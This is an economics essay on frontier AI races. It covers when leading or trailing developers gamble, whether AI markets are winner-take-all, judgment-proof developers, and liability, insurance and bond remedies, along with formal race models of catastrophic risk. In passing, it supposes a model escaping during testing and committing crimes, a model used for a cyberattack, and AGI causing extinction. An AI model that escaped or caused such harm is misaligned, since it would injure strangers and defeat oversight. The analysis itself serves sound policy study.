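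Dasgupta and Maskin proved that the market takes too much risk whenever very good outcomes are not too rare, which roughly means that an outcome that is 1% better has to be less than 1% rarer. Power-law outcomes, which venture returns resemble, don't meet this condition, and the market can then take too little risk. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also found that how far the risk companies choose differs from the risk society would choose depends on how skewed the outcomes are. So a winner-take-all prize gives a trailing company a strong reason to gamble, but the gamble isn't necessarily bad for everyone else. If the research can also cause an accident, the public faces a loss that neither table includes.

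Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competition leads teams to choose projects that are too similar. A team that tries something different makes it more likely that someone will succeed if the others fail, but the winner's prize doesn't reward it for that.

### When the leader gambles too

A race between AI developers lasts for years, and each can change course after seeing how the other is doing. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied an endless race between players who choose a high- or low-variance technology. He gave conditions under which the leader chooses the low-variance technology and the laggard chooses the high-variance one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* similarly found that in a race with two stages of innovation, the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to choose a riskier path.

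In Anderson and Cabral's *Go for broke or play it safe?* (2007), two players again affect only the variance of the race, not its average direction. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. In a working-paper version, Cabral and Anderson (2004), the players' income at any moment depends on who is ahead and by how much, and it has an upper and a lower limit. A player near the upper limit can therefore gain little from a bigger lead, and a player near the lower limit has little more to lose. But under a simple condition, both players gamble when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

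A company that is behind can also take risk by trying a different approach from the leader's, even if that approach is less likely to work. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, gives the example of laboratories that must each pick a material for a superconductor. If both pick the same one, they succeed or fail together, and the laggard stays behind. Suppose the leader's material has a 50% chance of working. If the laggard picks a different material with a 40% chance, and the two outcomes are independent, it has a 20% chance of succeeding while the leader fails.

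The leader would rather copy the laggard, just as a sailing boat ahead of a single opponent matches the opponent's turns. In Cabral's equilibrium, neither player's choice is fully predictable, but the laggard picks the less promising path more often than the leader does, so on average it falls further behind. If one path is much better than the other, both players take it.

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, lets the players give up. Staying in the race costs money, and only the current leader can win at any moment. The follower quits if it falls too far behind. Until then it always takes the risky option, however poor the average return. What the leader does depends on that return:

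- If the risky option is no better on average than the safe one, the leader never takes it.
- If it is somewhat better, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to quitting, in the hope of forcing it out.
- If it is much better, both players always take it.

When the prize is larger relative to the cost of competing, the follower stays in the race and keeps gambling for longer. In AI, investors will keep funding a developer that is behind if they think the prize is big enough, which lets it keep taking risks.

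All these models have two competitors. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) shows how adding more changes the leader's choice in a two-stage contest between equally able players. A leader with one rival always plays safe in the final stage, but a leader with two or more does so only if the lead is big enough, because there is a greater chance that one of them gets lucky.

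Suppose a leader is 10 points ahead and each rival's final score has a standard deviation of 20 points. Against one rival, the leader wins 69.1% of the time by taking no risk and 63.8% of the time by taking as much risk as the rival. Against two rivals, the leader wins 47.8% of the time by taking no risk and 48.3% by matching their risk, so matching is slightly better. If the lead over two rivals is 20 points, taking no risk is better again, with a 70.8% chance of winning compared with 63.4%.

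In the first stage of a contest with several rivals, everyone takes as much risk as possible, because whoever comes out ahead can then choose to protect the lead. For a race between three or more developers with similar models, this prediction is gloomier than the usual one that only developers who are behind take big risks.

### What fund managers do

Economists have tested these ideas mainly on mutual funds, which publish their returns and can change their risk quickly. A fund's managers usually earn a percentage of its assets, and investors put much more new money into the year's best performers than into average funds. So even with a plain percentage fee, managers' pay rises more steeply near the top of the rankings.

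Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at midyear increased their volatility over the rest of the year by more than winning funds did. This became the standard evidence that people who are behind take more risks. But Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the effect disappeared when he used daily returns instead of monthly ones. Returns on one day are correlated with returns on the next, which had biased the monthly estimates of volatility.

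Chen and colleagues used daily data from 1999 to 2022 and compared funds with others of the same style. The leading funds, those in the top fifth at the end of June, reduced their annualized volatility by 0.421% relative to funds in the middle, and the trailing funds reduced theirs by 0.337%. This similarity may explain why earlier comparisons of leading and trailing funds produced such different results.

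The size of the lead mattered much more than simply being ahead. A fund that was 10% ahead of the bottom of the leading group reduced its volatility by 6.31%, and leaders reduced it more when less of the year remained. This fits the idea that leaders protect a big lead. The trailing funds' caution doesn't fit the theory. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who are doing badly worry about losing their jobs, as managers of indebted companies do.

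Hedge funds, whose managers usually also receive a share of the profits, seem to behave differently. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) used confidential regulatory filings covering 10,274 fund-years between 2013 and 2022. Both the best and the worst performers at midyear became more volatile relative to their peers, and the worst drove the overall effect. In the second half of the year, the monthly volatility of a fund at the bottom was 0.2% higher than that of a fund at the top, while average monthly volatility was 4%. Funds whose investors could easily leave took on more risk after doing badly, and funds that borrowed took on less, perhaps because their lenders restrained them.

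The evidence that competitors take more risk when they fall behind is therefore mixed, and the effects are small. Fund managers should be easy to tempt into taking more risk, because they can do it in an afternoon by buying futures. An AI developer can't change its research plan nearly as fast. On the other hand, a fund that comes second keeps the money it already manages, so its managers have much less to gain from winning than a developer that expects to take the whole market. So the studies could either overstate or understate how much AI developers gamble when they fall behind.

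### Is AI a winner-take-all market?

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, which favors large companies. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years, and says developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. High fixed costs keep the number of suppliers small because few companies can spend this much, but they don't by themselves explain why a market would have only one.

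Control over computing power doesn't yet shut rivals out either. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic but also rent it computing power, as xAI has done. A large user base brings a developer revenue and information about what people want. But it doesn't make a model much more useful to the next customer, whereas a messaging service becomes more useful when friends join. A business can also use different models for different tasks.

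The best argument for expecting a single winner is that AI could speed up AI research. A developer whose models do most of its research might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI in this way. If that's right, no company has won the important prize yet, and we can't learn much about it from today's market shares.

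Today's market doesn't look winner-take-all. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, 2026, when only selected users had access to the model. On November 18 it ranked Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon matched Fable 5.2 fairly closely as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. If first place lasts a few weeks and a rival can offer similar quality for half the price, coming first isn't worth much by itself.

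Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a winner could charge. The best ones are only months behind the leading models. According to Mills, they can be cheaper to run, and the leading developers need to stop customers from switching to them. A lead of a few months would still be valuable if AI began to improve itself rapidly during that time, but many customers with ordinary uses could wait.

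Stock prices are consistent with either a shared market or a winner-take-all one. Investors recently valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at a reported $1.25 trillion. They may expect both companies to do well, but the same prices would make sense if they expected one to be worth $3 trillion and the other nothing, with Anthropic having a 58% chance of winning.

I wouldn't treat a few weeks of rankings as a forecast, but they do show that a small lead in model quality hasn't so far been enough to take the market. Whether a lead in automated research would be enough is much less certain.

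### When believing in the prize is enough

A developer decides how much risk to take before anyone knows whether there will be a single winner, so its incentives depend on what its leaders believe. The risk can be worth taking even if they think a single winner is unlikely. The trailing company in the earlier example loses $4 billion of ordinary income by taking the bold course, but its chance of finishing first rises by 22 percentage points. Suppose first place brings a $200 billion bonus if the market turns out to be winner-take-all, and no bonus otherwise. If the bonus exists, the added chance of winning it is worth about $44 billion. The gamble therefore pays if the company's leaders think there is more than about a 9% chance that the market will be winner-take-all.

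Public statements are a poor guide to whether people believe AI is a winner-take-all market. Founders raising money have an obvious reason to describe the prize as enormous, and politicians have reasons to describe AI as a contest. Mills reports that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September, when he repeated that he would not slow AI down. Spending is better evidence, since a company loses money if it is wrong. But Anthropic's promise to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure would also make sense if it expected a very large market with several profitable suppliers.

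Opinions within a company can differ too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because of safety concerns, told Mills that people at AI companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop. Someone with these doubts may have little say over which research projects go ahead, so the beliefs of founders and senior managers matter most.

A leading developer that does believe the winner will take everything has more reason to take risks if it thinks three or four companies are still level. Neither Google's first place in October nor the order in November looks like a lead that a company should protect under Chen and colleagues' model.

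## Catastrophic losses that exceed what a developer can pay

A developer that takes risks to win a race may do more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 has as much reason to avoid causing $30,000 of damage as to avoid causing $100,000, because either would cost them everything.

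### The harm and the bill

Suppose an accident has probability p and would cause harm H, and that the company has assets A. If the company must pay for any accident it causes, it expects to pay

p · min(H, A)

while society expects to lose p · H. Now let p depend on x, the amount the company spends on care. Society does best if the company keeps spending until one more dollar of care prevents only one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x) · H = 1. A company that cares only about averages stops when −p′(x) · A = 1. Each extra dollar usually reduces the risk by less than the one before, so when A is smaller than H the company stops too early.

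Shavell pointed out that a judgment-proof company may also take up an activity that it should avoid. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it considers only the $100 million it could lose.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI in 2026, imagined someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The resulting lawsuits would bankrupt the company several times over. Ball concluded that such a company has little incentive to prevent the attack if prevention is expensive today (quoted in Baker, 2026, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*).

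To add probabilities to Ball's example, suppose the $5 trillion loss has a 1% chance of happening, and the developer can halve that chance by spending $20 billion. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss from $50 billion to $25 billion, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss only from $8 billion to $4 billion, so the developer won't buy it. Even if the developer were worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $8.75 billion, which is less than the $20 billion cost.

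These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under the more common rule of negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accepted the $20 billion precaution as reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing even if the attack still happened. The precaution would then eliminate the developer's expected liability instead of halving it.

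| Value of the developer | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $800 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| $1.75 trillion | $8.75 billion | $17.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $50 billion |

The developer would buy the precaution under a negligence rule if the company were worth more than $2 trillion, and under strict liability if it were worth more than $4 trillion. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can lead some companies to take the right amount of care even if they couldn't pay for all the harm. But under that rule, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining 0.5% risk, which costs society $25 billion on average. It therefore has no reason to consider whether it should train the model at all.

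Both columns also assume that a court would hold the developer responsible, which is far from certain in Ball's example because a criminal carries out the attack. If the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of losing in court, all these savings fall by half.

Baker notes that much of a developer's value is goodwill, so a claim of $400 billion might be enough to bankrupt a company worth $800 billion. He treats $400 billion as the most it can lose. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, the company has a $40 million incentive to prevent it, compared with $500 million for society. The $40 million figure probably understates the company's incentive, because its owners lose the whole $800 billion when it collapses, even if victims can recover only half of that.

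Baker also shows that a large gap in incentives can produce a smaller gap in spending, because in his model the first dollars spent on safety do the most good. The company has less than a tenth of society's incentive to spend on safety, but it spends $13.3 million, more than a third of the ideal $35.2 million.

### Risk-averse owners

A company might be more careful than these averages suggest because its owners dread losing everything. Suppose the owners of the $800 billion developer value money in proportion to its square root, like the founder in Broughman and Wansley's example. They would pay about $8 billion to halve a 1% chance of ruin, which is twice as much as owners who care only about averages would pay, but still less than $20 billion.

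In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* (1997), Gollier, Koehl and Rochet proved that even a risk-averse company, when deciding how much to invest in a risky project, always takes more risk with limited liability than it would if it had to pay its losses in full. If the company's value falls below a certain level, it invests as much as it can in the hope of recovering.

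For example, suppose a company's owner can take a coin toss that wins $100 million on heads and loses $100 million on tails. A risk-averse owner who had to pay any loss in full would refuse, since the toss adds risk and its average gain is zero. Now suppose the owner can lose only what is in the company, and again values money by its square root. With $100 million in the company, the owner still refuses. With $16 million, the owner accepts, because the toss is as good as having $29 million for certain. The owner accepts whenever the company holds less than about $33 million.

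This fits a struggling developer better than a rich one. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't need to gamble on recovery, and its owners have strong reasons to keep it in business. But even the prospect of losing $800 billion gives them only a weak reason to prevent a loss of $5 trillion.

### Why victims are worse off than lenders

Before lending, lenders can demand covenants or a higher interest rate. Customers have some protection too, because they can buy from someone else. On this basis, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes AI accidents that harm customers from those that harm strangers. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a customer's systems, the developer may lose customers and have to pay damages. If a model escapes during testing and commits crimes against strangers, the victims never had a chance to refuse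 the product or negotiate its price.

In a bankruptcy, lenders who hold collateral collect from it before accident victims do, so a developer that borrows against its chips leaves less for anyone it injures. Most of what remains may be hard to sell. Trout observes that the assets of AI startups are mostly software, reputation and skilled employees, who can leave.

Limited assets can also encourage care slightly, because a developer could otherwise lose the money it spends on precautions to victims' claims. Trout notes that this effect hardly matters for rare disasters. In the $5 trillion example, it lowers the real cost of the $20 billion precaution by only about $100 million.

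### Losses a developer can pay, losses it can't, and extinction

Trout asked whether the main developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. In 2025, Trout thought such a bill might well bankrupt the startups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise more money. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion by Trout's figures. It could now pay such a bill from its cash on hand, but OpenAI's finances are still strained.

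*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion. Even a disaster that costly would equal only about 7% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Limited liability changes little for losses of this size, and the company has good reason to prevent them, provided that courts would make it pay.

The coronavirus pandemic better illustrates a loss that no developer could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that it cost the United States $16 trillion. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, damages would come to $10 trillion. The judgment-proof problem matters most for losses of this size, because nearly all of the loss falls on people who cannot collect compensation for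 it.

Making shareholders personally liable would reduce risk less than one might expect. Shavell thought it could help if shareholders had assets of their own and could control what the company did. The founders' stock in Anthropic would be worthless after a bankruptcy, so they couldn't use it to pay damages. Amazon and Google have other assets, but their shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

Extinction differs from other losses that exceed what a developer can pay because the owners would die too. That gives them a reason to avoid it even though no court could make them pay for it. Abolishing limited liability would not change their reasons to avoid extinction.

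Developers might still accept some risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the personal downside of an extinction risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future. Suppose an ordinary person would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, and a founder with $20 billion in stock would pay a thousand times as much, which is $10 million, or 0.05% of their stake. By their own valuation, the founder would be far better off with a plan that carried this risk but raised the value of their stake by 1%.

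The founder in this example counts their own death but not everyone else's. Economists call such harm to others an externality. It doesn't depend on a convex payoff or limited liability, so even a sole owner who had to pay every debt in full could make the same choice. AI Impacts adds that holding back does less good if someone else would take the same risk anyway. Ball's argument therefore works for a $5 trillion cyberattack. People often use limited liability to explain the acceptance of extinction risk too, but it explains much less there.

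Future generations also have no say in these risks. In remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh argued that extinction differs from a very large economic shock because it ends all future human welfare. He expects existing institutions to spend too little on preventing extinction, since much of the benefit would go to people in other countries or not yet born.

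### What investors make of extinction risk

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing, some of the company's staff warned that AI might destroy humanity. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts and investors whether the warnings bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" and explained that whether a company might end civilization doesn't usually come up in meetings.

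Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on revenue. He thought the danger might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions varied and some people feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute other shareholders.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about operational and security failures. He mentioned CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. A failure like that could make AI shares fall, and investors would still be alive to bear the losses.

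Treating the two risks differently makes financial sense. A hedge is an asset, such as an insurance policy or a bet against a company's shares, that pays out when something else goes wrong. No asset can hedge against extinction, because neither the person who owes the money nor the person owed it would be alive.

Standard asset-pricing theory leads to the same conclusion. The price of an asset depends on what it will pay in each possible future, how likely that future is, and how much people will value money in it. A 10% chance of extinction next year would make an AI company's shares less valuable, but it would reduce the value of government bonds and cash savings in the same proportion, so investors would have no reason to move money from one to the other. People might spend more now and save less, which would tend to raise interest rates, but AI shares needn't become cheaper relative to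 other assets.

Anthropic's share price therefore barely reflects how likely investors think extinction is. Managers can learn from the market how investors react to next quarter's revenue and to outages, but shareholders won't pay extra for a safer company. But investors could lose money in a disaster that left markets working, so they would have a reason to pay for protection against it.

### Stricter liability

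Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that courts should treat developing frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. People who do these things pay for the damage they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under this rule, an AI developer would have a reason to consider the danger that remains after its safety work when deciding whether a model is worth training.

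The main objection to strict liability is that it doesn't give the developer any more money to pay with. In the earlier table, it also gave the developer less reason than negligence did to buy the precaution. The Noema article accepts that strict liability can't address the largest harms, since courts can't enforce a judgment after human extinction or a disaster that destroys the legal system.

Weil proposes to address this problem by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal the same carelessness. Suppose the developer worth $800 billion creates a 20% chance of a small accident along with the 1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, and that any precaution reduces both risks by the same proportion. The developer couldn't pay $4.2 trillion of the catastrophe's cost, an expected shortfall of $42 billion. If courts added $210 billion to the damages for the small accident, the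 developer would again expect to pay the full cost of its conduct. Leaving aside the small accident's ordinary damages, halving both risks would then save the developer an expected $25 billion, the same amount it would save society.

But courts would have to estimate those probabilities, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that judges and juries could do so consistently. Trout adds that punitive damages of this kind might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Developers might also invest in good lawyers instead of safety research, or find ways to prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk.

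Shavell considered two other remedies that don't depend on a company's assets. Regulators can require particular precautions if they know which ones to require, and the threat of prison can deter managers who have nothing more to lose financially. But a company that follows every regulation still doesn't pay for the risk that remains.

### Compulsory insurance

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Shavell showed that such a company would buy no cover if it were risk-neutral, meaning that it cared only about its average outcome. If the law requires full cover, the company has to pay for the whole expected loss in advance through its premiums.

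Compulsory liability insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. Otherwise it can make matters worse. Shavell describes a utility with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. Without insurance, it might inspect the plant often to protect its $200 million. With insurance, it may decide that extra inspections aren't worth the cost if the insurer never notices them. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about insurance, and warns that the alternative of requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets can exclude some that should be allowed in.

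The more serious problem for AI is that a loss could far exceed the available insurance. Trout's $20 billion limit is 0.4% of a $5 trillion loss, and all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion. If the annual chance of the loss is 1%, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $200 million a year. Halving the risk would lower the premium by $100 million a year, far less than the cost of a $20 billion precaution.

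When Trout wrote in late 2025, insurers were adding more AI exclusions to their policies, though brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the smaller AI problems seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. Policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limited the payment for any single error, so a developer with a $5 million limit would receive $5 million for a data breach even if it led to 50 lawsuits. Trout concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

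Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, still favors a mandate, but less because developers are judgment-proof than because they are racing for market share, founders are overconfident, and safety research helps rivals who haven't paid for it. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

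A specialized insurer could help with that last problem. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares it to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but gets nothing for protecting them. A company that insures the whole neighborhood benefits from every fire it prevents. Trout therefore wants one insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, to insure a few large developers against catastrophes that harm outsiders. It could pay for safety research that all of them use and refuse to cover a developer with poor safeguards. These powers matter much more than the premium, but they depend on the insurer's willingness to stand up to the companies that own it.

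### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors instead of insurers. Insurance companies already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and they receive high interest unless a defined disaster occurs. If one does, some or all of their money goes toward covering the losses.

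Under the AI version, each developer would pay interest according to an independent rating of its safety. The article estimates that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand interest that covers this loss plus four to six times as much again, or 10% to 14% in total. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, their payments could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

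The first bonds would therefore cover at most a ten-thousandth of a $5 trillion loss. They would also lose money at a bad time for investors, because a serious AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares. Hurricane bonds, by contrast, are attractive partly because a storm in Florida has little effect on the stock market.

Deciding when the bonds should pay out is also hard. Waiting for a court judgment could leave victims without money for years. A rule based on something measurable, such as a model gaining access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might not trigger a payment in a real catastrophe. The bonds may be most useful as a source of information about risk. If investors refused to buy them at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators think, at least for disasters that investors expect to survive.

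### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it is, which officials could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue, among other things. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails.

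Suppose there are five developers worth $1 trillion each, and one of them has a 1% chance of causing the $5 trillion loss. If the loss occurred, each of the five would pay $1 trillion. Spending $20 billion to halve the risk would reduce the dangerous developer's expected payment by only $5 billion, the same as without the scheme. But it would also save each of the other four an expected $5 billion, for a total of $25 billion. All five would therefore gain from sharing the cost of the precaution, and the other four would gain from checking that the dangerous developer takes it.

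The scheme relies entirely on the rivals reaching such an agreement. Each of them would prefer the others to pay, and companies that guard their research closely would have to let competitors inspect it. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make clear that they may cooperate. The rivals might also be unable to pay after a catastrophe, because it would probably reduce the value of every AI company.

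A more familiar objection is that developers will be less careful if others share the cost of their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that others should pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, as in the example. He also considers having them pay sooner, since a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to someone less scrupulous, but this would weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. If rivals began to pay after the first $500 billion, the precaution would save the dangerous developer only $2.5 billion.

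Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme needs effective liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer responsible, its rivals have little to fear.

### Charging for the risk in advance

All of these arrangements except insurance premiums and bond interest depend on someone being able to pay after the disaster. Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the harm the run might cause. In the $5 trillion example, the fee would be $50 billion. Halving the risk would lower the fee by $25 billion, which would give the developer a reason to spend $20 billion on the precaution. The fee could even cover extinction, because it would tax the risk beforehand, even though the government couldn't compensate anyone afterward.

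The fee is hard to set because estimates of the risk vary widely. In the 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while a tenth said 25% or more. Developers know more about their own models than officials do, but they also want a low fee. Trout proposes surveying independent experts along with the developers, rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, and perhaps ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Trout accepts that this method needs more testing.

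A modest error in estimating the risk could undo the incentive. If officials put the chance of the $5 trillion loss at 0.5% instead of 1%, halving that chance would lower the fee by only $12.5 billion, and the developer would again skip the precaution. Even a correct fee of $50 billion would equal a year of OpenAI's revenue at its recent rate, so developers would have a strong reason to fight it or to train their models in another country.

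## Models of a race in which the catastrophe is shared by all

Liability rules and training fees are meant to make developers bear losses that would otherwise fall on other people. But a developer might accept a serious risk of catastrophe even if it had no debt, its owners held plain shares, and a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone. Several models of AI races make roughly these assumptions. In these models, a catastrophe also harms the developers that lose the race, and most developers still take the risk.

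### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

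A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But its AI is also more likely to fail by δ, which matters only if the team wins, and that has a probability of 1/n. In equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the two effects balance:

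s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Two teams | Four teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

An enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that companies may prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because coming first matters less than people think or because the disaster would damage an economy they depend on.

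Teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67% if each team knows only its own or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader does the same if it sees that its rival is close.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that each team chooses its level of safety once and the race then ends with a single AI. Real developers release powerful models within weeks of each other and can respond to what their rivals do.

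### When the least restrained developer sets the danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which every developer ends up with a product and any of them can cause the catastrophe. Each of N developers chooses a level x, which is higher the fewer restrictions it puts on its technology. A catastrophe happens if any developer's x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows beforehand. The probability of catastrophe, F(x_max), therefore depends only on x_max, the level chosen by the least restrained developer.

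If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins a prize with a probability that depends on how its x compares with the others'. A catastrophe costs every developer 1, and w is the value of the prize on the same scale. The expected payoff is

U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] · (x_i^α / Σx_j^α) · w_i − F(x_max)

where α measures how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. A developer more cautious than its rivals doesn't make anyone safer, because the danger depends on them, and it is less likely to win. Every developer therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches the least restrained one. They can stop at a common level x only if none of them would gain by going slightly further, which requires

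[(N − 1)/N²] · αw/(1 + w/N) ≤ ε(x)

Here w is the highest value anyone places on the prize, and ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when x rises by 1%.

Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, α is 3, and the risk rises in proportion to x. If one of two equal rivals raises its x by 1%, its chance of winning rises by 0.75 percentage points. With four equal rivals, the chance rises by only 0.56 points, a quarter less. Each developer's potential loss hardly changes. It is the loss from the catastrophe plus the developer's average prize, which comes to 1.05 times the catastrophe loss with two rivals and 1.025 times with four. Two rivals therefore take more risk than four, as the table of equilibrium risks shows.

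| How much a small advantage matters | Two rivals | Four rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α = 3 | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| α = 30 | 42% | 35% |

At a risk of 6.7%, each of the two rivals has an expected payoff of about −0.02. If both took almost no risk, each could expect nearly 0.05. A single developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway.

These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because one developer's caution achieves nothing if everyone else has abandoned restraint. Polborn suggests that developers would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, which is optimistic. A single threshold also probably does not apply to every developer, since they use different methods and one might have an accident with a model no more powerful than a rival's safe one.

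People differ in how much they value winning such a race. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who was at first horrified that the bomb might ignite the oceans and thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than take that chance. That view corresponds to a w of zero in the model. Compton later said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million, and the project continued after calculations put the chance slightly below that.

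### Racing toward a goal with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

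In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, it expects to lose by reaching AGI but races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

To illustrate, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and doom costs every firm 900.

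| Chance of doom | Expected payoff if the firm reaches AGI | Expected payoff if a rival does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | −45 |
| 10% | 0 | −90 |
| 15% | −50 | −135 |

If the chance of doom rises as more firms enter the race, the critical size in this illustration is the number of firms at which that chance reaches 10%. Beyond that point, every firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but each still does better by winning than by letting a rival win.

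Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can put more into safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated market. UChicago Harris also reports that if a firm can credibly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too.

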